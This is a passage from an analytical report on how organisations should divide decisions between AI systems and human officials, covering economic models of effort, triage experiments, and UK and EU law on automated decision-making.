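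Human authority: (1 − *Eβ*)*b* = *g*′(*h*)

AI authority: (1 − *E*)*b* = *g*′(*m*)

Under human authority, finding her favourite gives her *b* instead of the *Eβb* she could expect from the AI's recommendation. Under AI authority, her findings matter only when the AI has none, which happens with probability 1 − *E*. Since β is at most 1, *h* is never smaller than *m*. A better AI reduces her effort under both arrangements.

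The office does better with AI authority if *E* + (1 − *E*)*αm* is at least *αh* + (1 − *h*)*E*, after dividing by *B*. Subtracting *E* from both sides leaves (1 − *E*)*αm* ≥ (α − *E*)*h*. When *E* is at least α, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so AI authority always wins. When *E* is below α, AI authority wins if:

(1 − *E*)/(1 − *E*/α) ≥ *h*/*m*

The right-hand side shows how many times harder the caseworker works when the decision is hers.

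For example, suppose effort costs *e*²/2, *b* = *B* = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.5. Then *h* = 1 − 0.5*E* and *m* = 1 − *E*.

| *E* | Effort, human authority | Effort, AI authority | Office's payoff, human authority | Office's payoff, AI authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.720 | 0.688 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.725 | 0.700 |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.765 | 0.772 |
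| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.845 | 0.908 |

The two arrangements are equally good at *E* = 2/3. Below that, the office should let the caseworker decide, and above it the AI. (The working paper prints a shorter condition for this cost function that would always favour the AI, but it has the effort ratio upside down.)

In this model, the only advantage of giving the caseworker the final say is that she puts in more effort. At *E* = 0.5, if her effort stayed at 0.75, moving the final say to the AI would raise the office's payoff from 0.725 to 0.800, because the AI picks the better course. But her effort falls to 0.50 when the AI decides, which lowers the payoff by 0.100 to 0.700, slightly below the payoff when she decides.

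More surprisingly, the office gets 0.800 with no AI (first row), which is more than it gets with an AI that succeeds 70% of the time. To match that payoff, the AI needs an *E* of 0.75 if it has authority, or 0.8 if the caseworker does. However, this result assumes that the caseworker investigates every case fully when she has no AI, which few of Lipsky's overloaded officials could have done. If *b* is 0.5 instead of 1, she investigates only half as hard without an AI, and the office gets 0.4. Adding an AI with *E* = 0.5 and leaving her in charge then raises the payoff to about 0.61.

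### When a worse AI is better

Athey and colleagues sort AI systems into four types by who has the final say and whether the organisation wants the AI to be as good as possible.

| Type | Who has the final say | What the organisation wants from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | The AI | As much reliability as possible |
| Unreliable | The AI | Less reliability than is technically possible |
| Augmentation | The person | More reliability and less bias |
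| Antagonistic | The person | Some recommendations that the person dislikes |

Replacement suits an AI that nearly always succeeds. Augmentation suits a weaker AI working with people who share the organisation's aims and whose effort doesn't fall much as the AI improves. The other two types suit people whose effort responds strongly to the AI.

In the example with *b* = 1, the office's payoff falls and then rises as *E* increases, so the office should use either the best AI available or none. Partly weakening the AI can help, however, if the caseworker cares twice as much about the outcome (*b* = 2). Suppose the best available AI has an *E* of 0.8. Under AI authority, she would put in an effort of 0.4 and the office's payoff would be 0.864. If the office limited the AI to an *E* of 0.5, she would investigate every case fully and the payoff would be 0.900.

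The office would have to stick to that limit. Once the caseworker has finished investigating, the office would be tempted to run the stronger AI as well, and if she expects this, she will investigate less. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) notes a similar point in Aghion and Tirole's model, where a superior who stays uninformed makes a credible commitment not to intervene. An office that has already bought the stronger AI would find it hard to make such a commitment.

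An antagonistic AI makes it unpleasant for the person to rely on it. If the less motivated caseworker (*b* = 0.5) has the final say and an AI with *E* = 0.2 recommends the office's favourite, her effort is 0.45 and the office gets 0.47. If the AI instead recommends a course that is worth 0.8 to the office and nothing to her, her effort rises to 0.50 and the office gets 0.48. The gain is tiny, and some jobseekers would end up on a course that the office knows is not the best.

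Athey gives a more attractive example in Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* (2020). Managers who prefer to hire people like themselves would be happy with an AI that had learned their bias. An unbiased AI would annoy them, so they might read every application to argue for their own candidates. This AI is antagonistic only from the managers' point of view, because it makes the recommendations the company wants. But the managers' extra effort goes into defending their bias. The company could let the AI overrule the managers, but this would make them less motivated.

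### Recruiters and line judges

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people work less when they have a better AI. He hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, based only on mathematical ability. The applications used data from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

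Some recruiters had no AI, while the others knew whether theirs was right about 75%, 85% or over 99% of the time. After 12 practice applications, recruiters with the 75% AI followed its advice on about 53% of applications, compared with 74% for those with the 85% AI. They also spent about 30 seconds on each application, compared with about 19 seconds for those with the 85% AI. The two groups did not clearly differ in how often they clicked to reveal more information.

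The effect on the decisions was much weaker. Recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, about 75.4% with the 75% AI and 74.4% with the 85% one. The gap between the last two could easily be due to chance. On a 10-point measure that also counted their confidence, recruiters did better with the worse AI by a clearer margin, but the difference was only borderline statistically significant. Most of the benefit of the worse AI came from more experienced recruiters, who did less well than novices when the AI was nearly perfect.

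Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, notes that the recruiters with the 85% AI would have done far better by accepting all its recommendations. The sensible conclusion for this task is to let the AI decide, since a worse AI would only have kept the recruiters occupied. Collins also doubts that the finding on accuracy would replicate, because the recruiters' instructions differed by only a few words and a percentage.

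The experiment also contradicts part of the theory, which predicts that recruiters without an AI would work hardest. They spent only 20 seconds on each application, 10 seconds less than those with the 75% AI, perhaps because checking a doubtful recommendation itself takes time. The case for human authority depends on people working less when they lose the final say, but Dell'Acqua's experiment couldn't test this because the recruiters always had it.

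Evidence from professional tennis comes closer to testing that. From 2006, players at many tournaments could challenge a call, and the Hawk-Eye camera system then decided whether the ball was in. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compares officials' first calls with and without this review. If officials had relied on Hawk-Eye to correct their mistakes, their first calls should have become less accurate. For balls within 100 mm of the line, the error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower under review, but the difference was not statistically significant.

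The officials changed which mistakes they made. Wrong "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points among balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, while wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 percentage points among balls that landed up to 20 mm inside it. Officials seem to have avoided wrong "out" calls because they were more awkward to correct. An "out" call stops the rally, so if Hawk-Eye reverses it, the umpire has to decide whether to replay the point or award it, and players may argue.

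In Athey and colleagues' model, the caseworker's only loss when the AI's choice replaces hers is the difference in value between the two options. A line judge whose call is overturned is also corrected in front of a stadium full of people watching the replay. Giving a machine the final say may therefore reduce people's effort less where it publicly corrects their decisions than where it quietly makes the decisions for them.

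### Paying people to check

In the basic model, the AI either identifies the right course or reports nothing, so it makes no hidden mistakes. In practice, an official often has to work out whether a confident recommendation is wrong. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) explains why a rational person may not bother. Suppose she would be right 90% of the time working alone and the AI is right 85% of the time. If a right answer is worth 10 more to her than a wrong one, her extra accuracy is worth 0.5. She will accept the AI's answer if the effort of working alone outweighs that gain, even though she is the better judge. The paper proposes a bonus for independent decisions.

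Paying a checker for accuracy becomes more expensive as the AI improves. Suppose the AI is wrong with probability *p*, and a checker who puts in effort *e* catches a share *e* of its mistakes at a cost to her of *e*²/2. If she earns *R* for each correct result, she does best by choosing *e* = *pR*. To get her to catch half of the mistakes, the employer must pay 5 per correct result when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and 50 when it is wrong 1% of the time. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that every payment rule based only on accuracy has this problem. More complicated rules can at best slow the rise in cost.

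Their solution is to plant some cases with deliberately wrong AI answers and pay the checker a bonus for each one she corrects. If 5% of cases are planted and the bonus is 10, the checker again chooses an effort of 0.5. The expected bonus is only 0.25 per case, no matter how rarely the AI makes real mistakes. The checker must not be able to recognise the planted cases, or she will make an effort only on those. A benefits agency would also have to use invented or closed cases, because a wrong recommendation in a live claim could leave someone unable to pay the rent.

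*When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative article on research by Bastani and Cachon, suggests that oversight is also easier when an AI is predictably good at some tasks and bad at others. People then know which tasks to check and needn't stay alert through thousands of correct answers.

Employers may instead give up on careful work and redesign the job. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) assumes that AI makes acceptable work much easier but excellent work only slightly easier. Suppose a good result is worth 40 to a firm. Careful work always produces a good result, and minimal effort produces one 80% of the time. The worker needs 5 to compensate her for careful work and 2 for minimal effort. The firm can't observe effort and pays only for good results, so it has to pay at least (5 − 2)/0.2 = 15 for each one to make careful work worthwhile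 for her. That leaves a profit of 25. If she could get 8 elsewhere, a minimal-effort job would have to pay 8 + 2 = 10 on average and would leave an average profit of 22, so the firm chooses careful work.

Now AI lowers the two effort costs to 4.5 and 1. The pay needed for careful work rises to 3.5/0.2 = 17.5, and the profit from it falls to 22.5. The minimal job now pays 9 and leaves a profit of 23, so the firm switches to it. The firm's profit has dropped from 25 to 23 and the worker's gain after effort from 10 to 8, even though AI made both kinds of work easier. Fahn and colleagues expect such firms to replace jobs that rely on discretion with narrower, more standardised ones. A worker may therefore lose her discretion even if nobody decides to give the AI the final say.

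### Prediction and judgment

The AI in Athey and colleagues' model can determine how much each course of action is worth to the office. This combines two abilities that *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) separates. Prediction means using known information to generate new information, such as the probability that a card payment is fraudulent. Judgment means working out what each action is worth in each situation. For instance, a bank has to decide how bad it is to refuse an honest customer or approve a fraud. The best cut-off, *F*/(*F* + *M*), depends only on judgment because *F* and *M* are the costs of those two mistakes.

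Better prediction can make judgment more valuable. A doctor who doesn't know whether a mass in the liver is malignant might have to think through the consequences of a biopsy both if it is and if it isn't. With a reliable prediction, she has to think carefully about only the predicted case. Agrawal and colleagues find that prediction and judgment make each other more valuable when judgment is slow or difficult. When judgment is quick, the doctor could have considered both cases without the prediction, so prediction and judgment are partly substitutes.

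This economic model assumes that only people can exercise judgment. That assumption looks less safe than it did in 2019, because a current language model can produce a reasoned assessment of how much harm a refusal would do. An agency must still decide whether to adopt that assessment. If the agency can settle in advance how much harm each kind of mistake does, the system builders use those values to set the cut-off, and they hold the discretion. If the harm depends on facts that emerge in an interview, such as a claimant's sick child, there is a stronger case for leaving the final say to the official who hears them.

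### What the payoffs leave out

Confident mistakes by the AI can make human authority the better choice. At *E* = 0.9 in the first example, AI authority gives the office 0.908 and human authority gives it 0.845. Suppose the AI mistakenly picks the course with the bankrupt provider in 2% of its choices, and that course is worth −9 to the office. The average value of an AI choice then falls from 1 to 0.98 − 0.18 = 0.8. If the caseworker's effort stays the same, AI authority now gives 0.728 and human authority 0.764. She would probably work harder, since a bankrupt provider is also bad for her. Athey and colleagues consider an AI that sometimes recommends a worse option, but not one that confidently picks a disastrous one.

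The model also has no appeals. A cheap and quick appeal would reduce the harm from such mistakes and strengthen the case for AI authority, if the people affected knew they could use it. Many Robodebt recipients could not tell that their debts were wrong. The model also assumes that who makes a decision doesn't matter if the result is the same. But a claimant might accept a refusal from someone who has listened to her and resent the same refusal from a machine, and a public agency may have good reason to care about that.

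The model's largest simplification is that a single principal knows what she wants and sets the AI's reliability and bias accordingly. In the agencies described earlier, legislators, managers, analysts and vendors made those choices, often with different aims. An analyst who wants few complaints from staff could train the AI to recommend what caseworkers already prefer. In the model, the AI would then recommend the caseworker's favourite option, which is worth α to the office instead of 1, and giving the AI authority would lose its only advantage over letting the caseworker decide.

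## Dividing cases between the machine and the person

Under selective automation, which Dutch tax and benefits agencies already use, software makes the final decision in some cases and people make it in others. Someone has to write the rule that assigns each case to software or a person, and researchers who work on algorithmic triage study what that rule should be.

### Algorithmic triage

An algorithm can be better than experts on average and still be the wrong choice for some cases. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, studied this with photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors examine for damage from diabetes. Doctors misjudged about 5.5% of the images and the algorithm about 4%. Dividing the images well between them reduced the error rate to about 3.5%.

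The algorithm made no mistakes on roughly 40% of the images, but on about 5% it was more likely than the doctors to be wrong. Automating the images it handled well also freed more doctors to look at each of the others.

This saving of effort can make some automation worthwhile even if the algorithm makes more errors than people on every type of case. Suppose an office has ten hours for ten claims, five easy and five hard. Officials who spend an hour on each claim get 4% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones wrong, an average of 12%. The algorithm gets 5% and 25% wrong, an average of 15%. If the office automates the easy claims, officials can spend two hours on each hard one. If that reduces their errors on hard claims to 12%, the overall error rate falls to 8.5%.

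To use such a rule, the software has to estimate whether it or the person is more likely to be right about each new case. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train a classifier, which predicts the answer, together with a "rejector", which determines whether to use that prediction or refer the case to an expert. If all mistakes are equally bad, the best rule is to refer a case when the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to be right.

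Training the classifier together with the rule that assigns cases lets the classifier specialise. If a platform's moderators are good at recognising sarcasm, a simple classifier can ignore sarcastic posts and concentrate on the kinds of posts that moderators misjudge. It would then do badly on a test that included every post, but the platform as a whole would make fewer mistakes.

Private information is harder to handle because the rejector has to predict when it will matter without seeing it. If nothing in a claimant's file suggests that a phone call would change the decision, the software may refuse the claim automatically, and the benefits officer will never make the call.

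Whoever sets the routing rule therefore decides which cases a person sees. An official may have complete discretion over the cases that reach her desk but none over the nine in ten that don't. An outside vendor can have a similar influence even if a person formally decides every case. *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability* (Yang, 2025) models an official who can act on a vendor's advice at once or spend resources on a fuller review. The vendor, which shares the cost of mistakes, does best to design its advice around the point at which the official would open a review, even if this hides differences between scores. The advice then helps determine which cases get a careful look.

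### One curve for every design

People's accuracy also depends on what the software shows them. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) builds this into the routing rule. The task is to classify statements as true or false, unlike in the experiment with radiologists, which Agarwal and Moehring also worked on.

Let *x* be the AI's probability that a statement is true. It must be calibrated, which means 70% of statements with an *x* of 0.7 are true. *V*(*x*) is the probability that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing *x*.

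If the software decided alone, it would call a statement true when *x* is above 0.5 and false when it is below. It would be right with probability *x* in the first case and 1 − *x* in the second, so its accuracy is whichever is larger, or max(*x*, 1 − *x*). The designer should therefore automate a case when:

max(*x*, 1 − *x*) > *V*(*x*)

For example, the AI alone would correctly judge 80% of statements with an *x* of 0.2. If people who see that number are right only 73% of the time, the designer should automate those statements. People who used the advice perfectly would be right at least 80% of the time, because they could always copy the AI's answer. Automation can therefore improve accuracy in this framework only where people use the advice badly, although it might save time anywhere.

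The same curve can predict the accuracy of designs that nobody has tried. Suppose the software refers equal numbers of statements with an *x* of 0.4 and 0.6, but tells people only that half of the referred statements are true. Agarwal and colleagues assume that people respond only to this overall probability, so people's accuracy would be *V*(0.5). If people saw each statement's *x*, their accuracy would be the average of *V*(0.4) and *V*(0.6). Showing *x* is at least as accurate as hiding it whenever the curve is convex, meaning that it bends upwards.

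Earlier triage methods treated people's accuracy on each case as fixed, but the routing rule can change it. Suppose software automatically accepts every statement with an *x* above 0.58 and refers the rest to people without showing them the score. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that a triage method based on unaided people's past decisions would predict 61.2% accuracy on the referred statements. Their own method predicts 65.3%, because people who know that the software has already accepted the statements likely to be true will be more likely to call the rest false.

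### The fact-checking experiment

To estimate *V*(*x*), Agarwal and colleagues recruited 1,501 American adults online in July 2024 and gave each 30 statements based on Wikipedia. Participants saw a probability from GPT-4o, then a leading model. GPT-4o had no internet access, but participants could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct classification, plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with their accuracy.

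Participants were right 73.5% of the time and the AI 73.3%, but the two did well on different statements. When *x* was 0.5 and the AI's answer was no better than a coin toss, people were right 62% of the time. When *x* was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they would have done better by copying the AI. The best design was therefore to automate those confident cases and refer the others to people. The curve was roughly convex, so people should see the exact probability for each case they decide.

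In September 2024, 2,000 new participants tested five designs, with eight statements under each. The table compares the results with the predictions from the first stage.

| Design | Predicted accuracy | Second-stage accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases; people see its probability for the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases; unaided people decide the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% |
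| People decide every case and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| AI decides every case | 73.3% | No participants needed |
| People decide every case and see one of three rounded probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| Unaided people decide every case | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The "unaided" participants didn't get the AI's advice, but they still knew what share of the statements was true. Calling every statement true would have been right about 65% of the time, and these participants did only a few percentage points better than that crude rule.

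All the predictions were within 1.6 points of the results. The largest error was for unaided people, who did better than predicted, probably because the statements on which the AI was confident were also a little easier for people. This breaks the assumption that only the overall probability matters, but the effect is too small to change which design is best.

Selective automation beat full automation by 1.6 points, so people contributed something. It also took much less of their time than deciding every statement with AI advice, which took them about 45 seconds per statement. When the AI decided the high-confidence cases and people decided the rest, the average across all statements, including automated ones, fell to 20 seconds with advice and 16 without.

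### Why the advice added so little

When the AI decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its probability for the others raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The remaining cases had an *x* between about 0.33 and 0.69, and a person learns little from being told that a statement is 55% likely to be true. The advice helped much more when people decided every case, because it then included the confident predictions, but the AI would have decided those cases more accurately alone.

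People underused the AI's confident predictions mainly because they trusted their own research too much. Of the statements that first-stage participants rated as certainly false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised people's accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their neglect of the AI's evidence would have raised it by only 0.1.

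In the formula that described the radiologists' odds, the fact-checkers' weights are 0.8 on the AI's evidence and 1.6 on their own. Suppose true and false statements are equally common, a participant's own research gives odds of 3 to 1 that a statement is true, and independent evidence from the AI gives odds of 4 to 1 that it is false. The correct odds that the statement is true are 3 × 1/4 = 0.75, so "false" is the better answer. The participant instead arrives at 3^1.6 × (1/4)^0.8, or about 1.9, and answers "true".

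The radiologists had weights of 0.26 and 0.87, so they mostly gave the AI too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice. Two experiments on different tasks can't establish this.

People also made less effort when the AI was confident, as the economic model of effort predicts. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when *x* was 1 than when it was 0.5. But this hardly affected the quality of their own evidence overall, so the argument for hiding or weakening the AI's advice doesn't apply here.

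A designer might exaggerate the scores to make people follow them, for example by showing 100% whenever the real figure is at least 75%. A designer who assumed people would believe these numbers would expect 74.7% accuracy. If people learned to recognize the exaggeration, accuracy would be 73.3%, slightly worse than with the real scores.

### A stronger AI

Researchers can also use the curve to estimate, without recruiting more people, how a better AI would change the best design. Agarwal and colleagues did this for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, using 5,000 of the statements. With web access, the model alone was right 86.4% of the time. They estimated that selective automation would reach 86.7%, and that people who saw the model's probability for every case would reach 83.0%.

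The best design would still refer 139 of every 1,000 statements to people, compared with 455 for GPT-4o. But most of those statements would be near the edge of the range in which people have an advantage, so checking them would add only three or four correct answers, compared with about 23 for GPT-4o.

Even this may overstate how much the people would contribute. Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 of Sol's apparent mistakes and found that in 12 the official answer was wrong or ambiguous. If that proportion held for all its apparent mistakes, Sol would be wrong about 5% of statements, not 14%. The estimate also assumes that people would respond to a probability from Sol as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o.

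### When people and the AI share evidence

Fact-checkers had a search engine that the model lacked, so the two used fairly different evidence. Their assessments were only weakly correlated after controlling for whether the statement was true. By contrast, child-protection staff and a screening tool may use many of the same records.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models this overlap. The person and the AI each have some clues from a common pool, and λ is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Like the radiologists, the person in the model treats the AI's advice as independent evidence.

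Suppose the person's own evidence and general background knowledge each have a precision of 1, where higher precision means less random error. The AI's evidence has a precision of *a*. The average squared errors are:

Person alone: 1/2

AI alone: 1/(1 + *a*)

Person with advice: 1/(2 + *a*) + 2λ*a*/(2 + *a*)²

The last term is the penalty for overlap. Shared clues make the advice less informative, and the person also counts them twice. If two-thirds of the AI's clues are shared, the best arrangement changes as the AI improves:

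| AI's precision | Error, person alone | Error, person with advice | Error, AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.500 | 0.510 | 0.769 |
| 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.488 | 0.526 |
| 1.3 | 0.500 | 0.462 | 0.435 |

Advice from the weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, advice from the middling one improves them, and the strongest AI should decide alone. If the overlap were below one half, even the weak AI's advice would help. If it were above three-quarters in this example, the person with advice would never do better than both the person alone and the AI alone.

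Amin and colleagues conclude that as AI improves, automation eventually becomes the best choice. This assumes that people never learn to allow for the overlap between their evidence and the AI's. Someone who did allow for it would always do at least as well with the AI's advice as the AI would alone. They therefore recommend training people to recognise shared evidence and training AI systems to predict what people miss.

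Overlap also creates a problem for *V*(*x*). Suppose a person has exactly the same evidence as the AI. If she learns that *x* is 0.5, her own evidence is also inconclusive, so she can only guess. If she learns instead that *x* is either 0 or 1, with equal chances, she can work out which from her own evidence and will always be right. The overall probability is 0.5 in both cases, so a single *V*(0.5) can't describe both. An agency whose staff rely on the same files as the software would need to test each design directly or use a more complicated model.

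In loan decisions, the person's information can overlap even more with the AI's. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, asked 149 loan specialists to make 60 decisions each about real applications whose repayment outcomes were known. The specialists had no useful information beyond what the AI used. Some saw the AI's full probability of repayment, while others saw only whether it was above a threshold. Specialists were 4 points more accurate with a 50% threshold than with the full probability, and 6 points more accurate than with no AI.

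Hiding information can improve decisions by making different cases look the same to the person deciding. A cautious specialist who sees a 55% chance of repayment may reject the loan. If she sees only "above 50%", which also covers applicants at 90%, she may approve it. She would have approved the applicant at 90% anyway, so the vaguer message corrects the decision at 55% without changing the one at 90%.

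The 4-point gain was about 40% of the possible improvement. The specialists had no information beyond what the AI had, so always following the AI would have gained about 10 points. Dreyfuss and Hoong keep a person in charge because lenders often do, partly to limit legal liability. Under their design, the specialist keeps formal authority, but whoever chooses the threshold gains real authority over borderline loans.

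In the fact-checking experiment, rounding the probability into three levels had no clear benefit, probably because those participants had useful information of their own. But when Agarwal and colleagues changed the goal from accuracy to agreement with the AI, a two-level message was best for those participants too. An agency that wants its staff to comply with the AI may therefore have a reason to give them less information.

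### What the routing rule requires

The fact-checking rule treats all mistakes as equally bad. Weighting them differently can change whether the machine or a person should decide a case. Suppose a benefit claim has a 20% risk of fraud, and an official who reviews such claims is right 75% of the time, whether or not the claim is honest. Approving the claim automatically is right 80% of the time, so under this rule the agency automates the decision. Now suppose a missed fraud counts as a loss of 4 and a wrongly rejected claim as a loss of 1. Automatic approval has an expected loss of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, and automatic rejection has the same expected loss, 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The official's expected loss is (0.2 × 0.25 × 4) + (0.8 × 0.25 × 1) = 0.4, so the agency should refer the claim to the official.

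A mistake may also be worse if a machine makes it, for example because nobody is likely to notice and correct it. Raghu and colleagues found that this need not rule out automation. Even a simple measure of the algorithm's uncertainty identified a group of eye images, 35% of the total, on which the algorithm made no mistakes. A better method raised that share to 44%. These results come from a test set, though, so they don't guarantee that the algorithm will make no mistakes on future patients.

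The cut-offs of 0.33 and 0.69 apply to ordinary people checking politically neutral statements for less than about an hour. Experienced tax inspectors would have a different curve, and it might change after they had seen only difficult returns for several years. An agency would have to measure its own staff and repeat the measurement.

The agency would also have to keep the AI's probabilities calibrated. Suppose software automatically pays claims with an estimated 3% risk of fraud, and fraudsters learn what those claims look like, so the true risk rises to 10%. Because nobody investigates these claims, the change will not appear in the data, and the software will keep paying them. The agency could send a random sample of the confident cases to officials, much as DWP mixes a control group into the advance requests its staff review. Those checks would seem wasteful under the routing rule, but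 the agency would need them to tell when the rule had stopped working.

Both *V*(*x*) and calibration require a correct answer to compare decisions with. Wikipedia statements mostly have one, though Agarwal and colleagues disagreed with the official label for three of the 50 they reviewed and could not settle another three. A benefits agency can often establish what a claimant earned. But if the law lets an official either waive a debt or collect it, neither choice is incorrect, so the official's accuracy is undefined. The agency could instead measure agreement with a panel of senior staff. The software would then automate the waiver decisions it could predict from the panel's past choices, and the panel would hold the discretion even in cases the panel never saw.

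## How the law separates automated from assisted decisions

When an agency sends some cases to software and others to staff, different legal rules apply to the two groups. In Britain, a claimant rejected by software alone has rights that she may lack if an official rejects her after looking at the same score. Whether she has those rights then depends on how much the official did before signing the decision.

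### The British test

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* rewrote the rules on automated decisions in the UK GDPR, Britain's version of the EU's data protection law. The new Articles 22A to 22D have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. They cover significant decisions, which have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, such as the refusal of a benefit or a loan. Such a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

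If a solely automated decision uses personal data, Article 22C requires the organisation to inform the person about it, let them make representations, provide human intervention and let them contest the result. The previous law prohibited most such decisions. Organisations can now generally make them if they provide these safeguards, although tighter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records. A decision with meaningful human involvement falls outside Article 22C, even if a score strongly influenced the official.

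The law firm Hogan Lovells stresses the difference between human involvement and human intervention. Involvement happens while a decision is being made, and can take it outside the rules on automated decisions. Intervention happens afterwards, as a safeguard for people subject to an automated decision.

The Act doesn't say what makes involvement meaningful. Anyone judging the question must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. A minister can also settle the question for particular kinds of case, with Parliament's approval. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, proposes a fuller definition in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making. It would treat people's roles as follows:

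| What the person does | Is this meaningful involvement? |
|---|---|
| Designs or builds the system | No, because this happens long before any individual decision |
| Enters the facts, after which the system decides | No |
| Checks an occasional sample of decisions | Not in the cases that nobody checks |
| Approves the result as a formality | No |
| Considers the relevant data before the result takes effect, with the training and authority to change it | Yes |
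| Reconsiders the result after a complaint | No, this is human intervention |

A person can therefore have considerable discretion over a decision without being involved in it in the legal sense. A caseworker who raises a child's scores until the software produces the payment she wants has largely controlled the result, but the draft guidance would still class the decision as automated. This does not disadvantage the family, because the classification would give them the right to contest a significant decision.

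The draft is less clear about fixed rules. The ICO says a system makes a decision only if it evaluates or analyses personal information, not if it merely applies a simple rule that a person has set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. An agency might argue that Robodebt's averaging was such a rule, but the argument would probably fail, because the software compared people's incomes and the ICO lists penalties and tax liabilities among the outcomes with legal effects. Still, it would be odd if an agency could avoid the safeguards by using a cruder algorithm.

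The Act sets a much looser test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are entirely automated only if the process gives nobody an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the result. A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated if an officer had that opportunity but never used it. Formal authority is enough to meet this test, although the general test requires something closer to real authority.

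Organisations have a reason to describe their systems as assistance, and those that check the outputs least have the most to gain from doing so. According to the ICO's impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), only 1% of British businesses that handle digital personal data, and 10% of large ones, reported using automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO adds that many organisations classify their systems as "decision support", and infers that people remain involved in them. In a survey it cites, 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, but only 67% reported significant checking.

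The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. In *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), Arnold & Porter expects that courts will have to take the code into account. The guidance was still a draft in August 2026, so an agency relying on it then could not be sure the definition would last.

### When the score is the decision

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide whether a credit score could itself be such a decision.

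A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it gave her the score and a rough account of its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

If the Court of Justice had accepted this, the woman could not have got an explanation from anyone. The agency had the information but would not have counted as making an automated decision, and the lender might have made one but generally lacked the information. The court therefore held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a bank refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. The Court of Justice also interpreted Article 22 as a prohibition in principle,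 which applies even if nobody complains.

The ruling comes close to a legal test of real authority, because the court looked past the institution that formally refuses the loan. But a bank that agrees with the score isn't necessarily rubber-stamping it, and the court didn't say how to distinguish a bank whose staff investigate from one that never looks, or what rate of agreement is too high. British courts may consider the ruling but need not follow it, since it came after the UK left the EU. The ICO's draft defines a decision broadly enough that a score could count as one in Britain too.

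In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on the case of a customer who could not get a mobile phone contract after a poor automated credit assessment. NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores* reports that the court reaffirmed its SCHUFA ruling. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* reports that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles behind the result, but not to the algorithm itself.

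National regulators have used these rulings against credit agencies. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* describes an Austrian energy supplier that confirmed a customer's online application and rejected it about a minute later. The regulator found that no person had taken part in the rejection. In September 2025 it barred the credit agency KSV1870 from scoring this customer for automated decisions unless the customer consents.

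A person who wants an explanation must still show that a decision took place. In a case before Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), a mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in 2019, and the data protection authority had ordered the credit agency to explain the score. A lower court dismissed the agency's appeal because companies could rely on the score when choosing which payment methods to offer. The higher court overturned that judgment in June 2026 because the lower court had not established that the score strongly guided a particular decision and that this decision significantly affected the man. A customer who never learns why a shop refused to let them pay by invoice may find that difficult to prove.

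### The Austrian job advisers

Austria's public employment service built a system that assisted decisions rather than automating them, according to the court that examined it. The software estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work from characteristics such as age, gender, education and health, then put them in one of three groups. People in the lowest group could use 90–95% of the available support but not the expensive specialised training.

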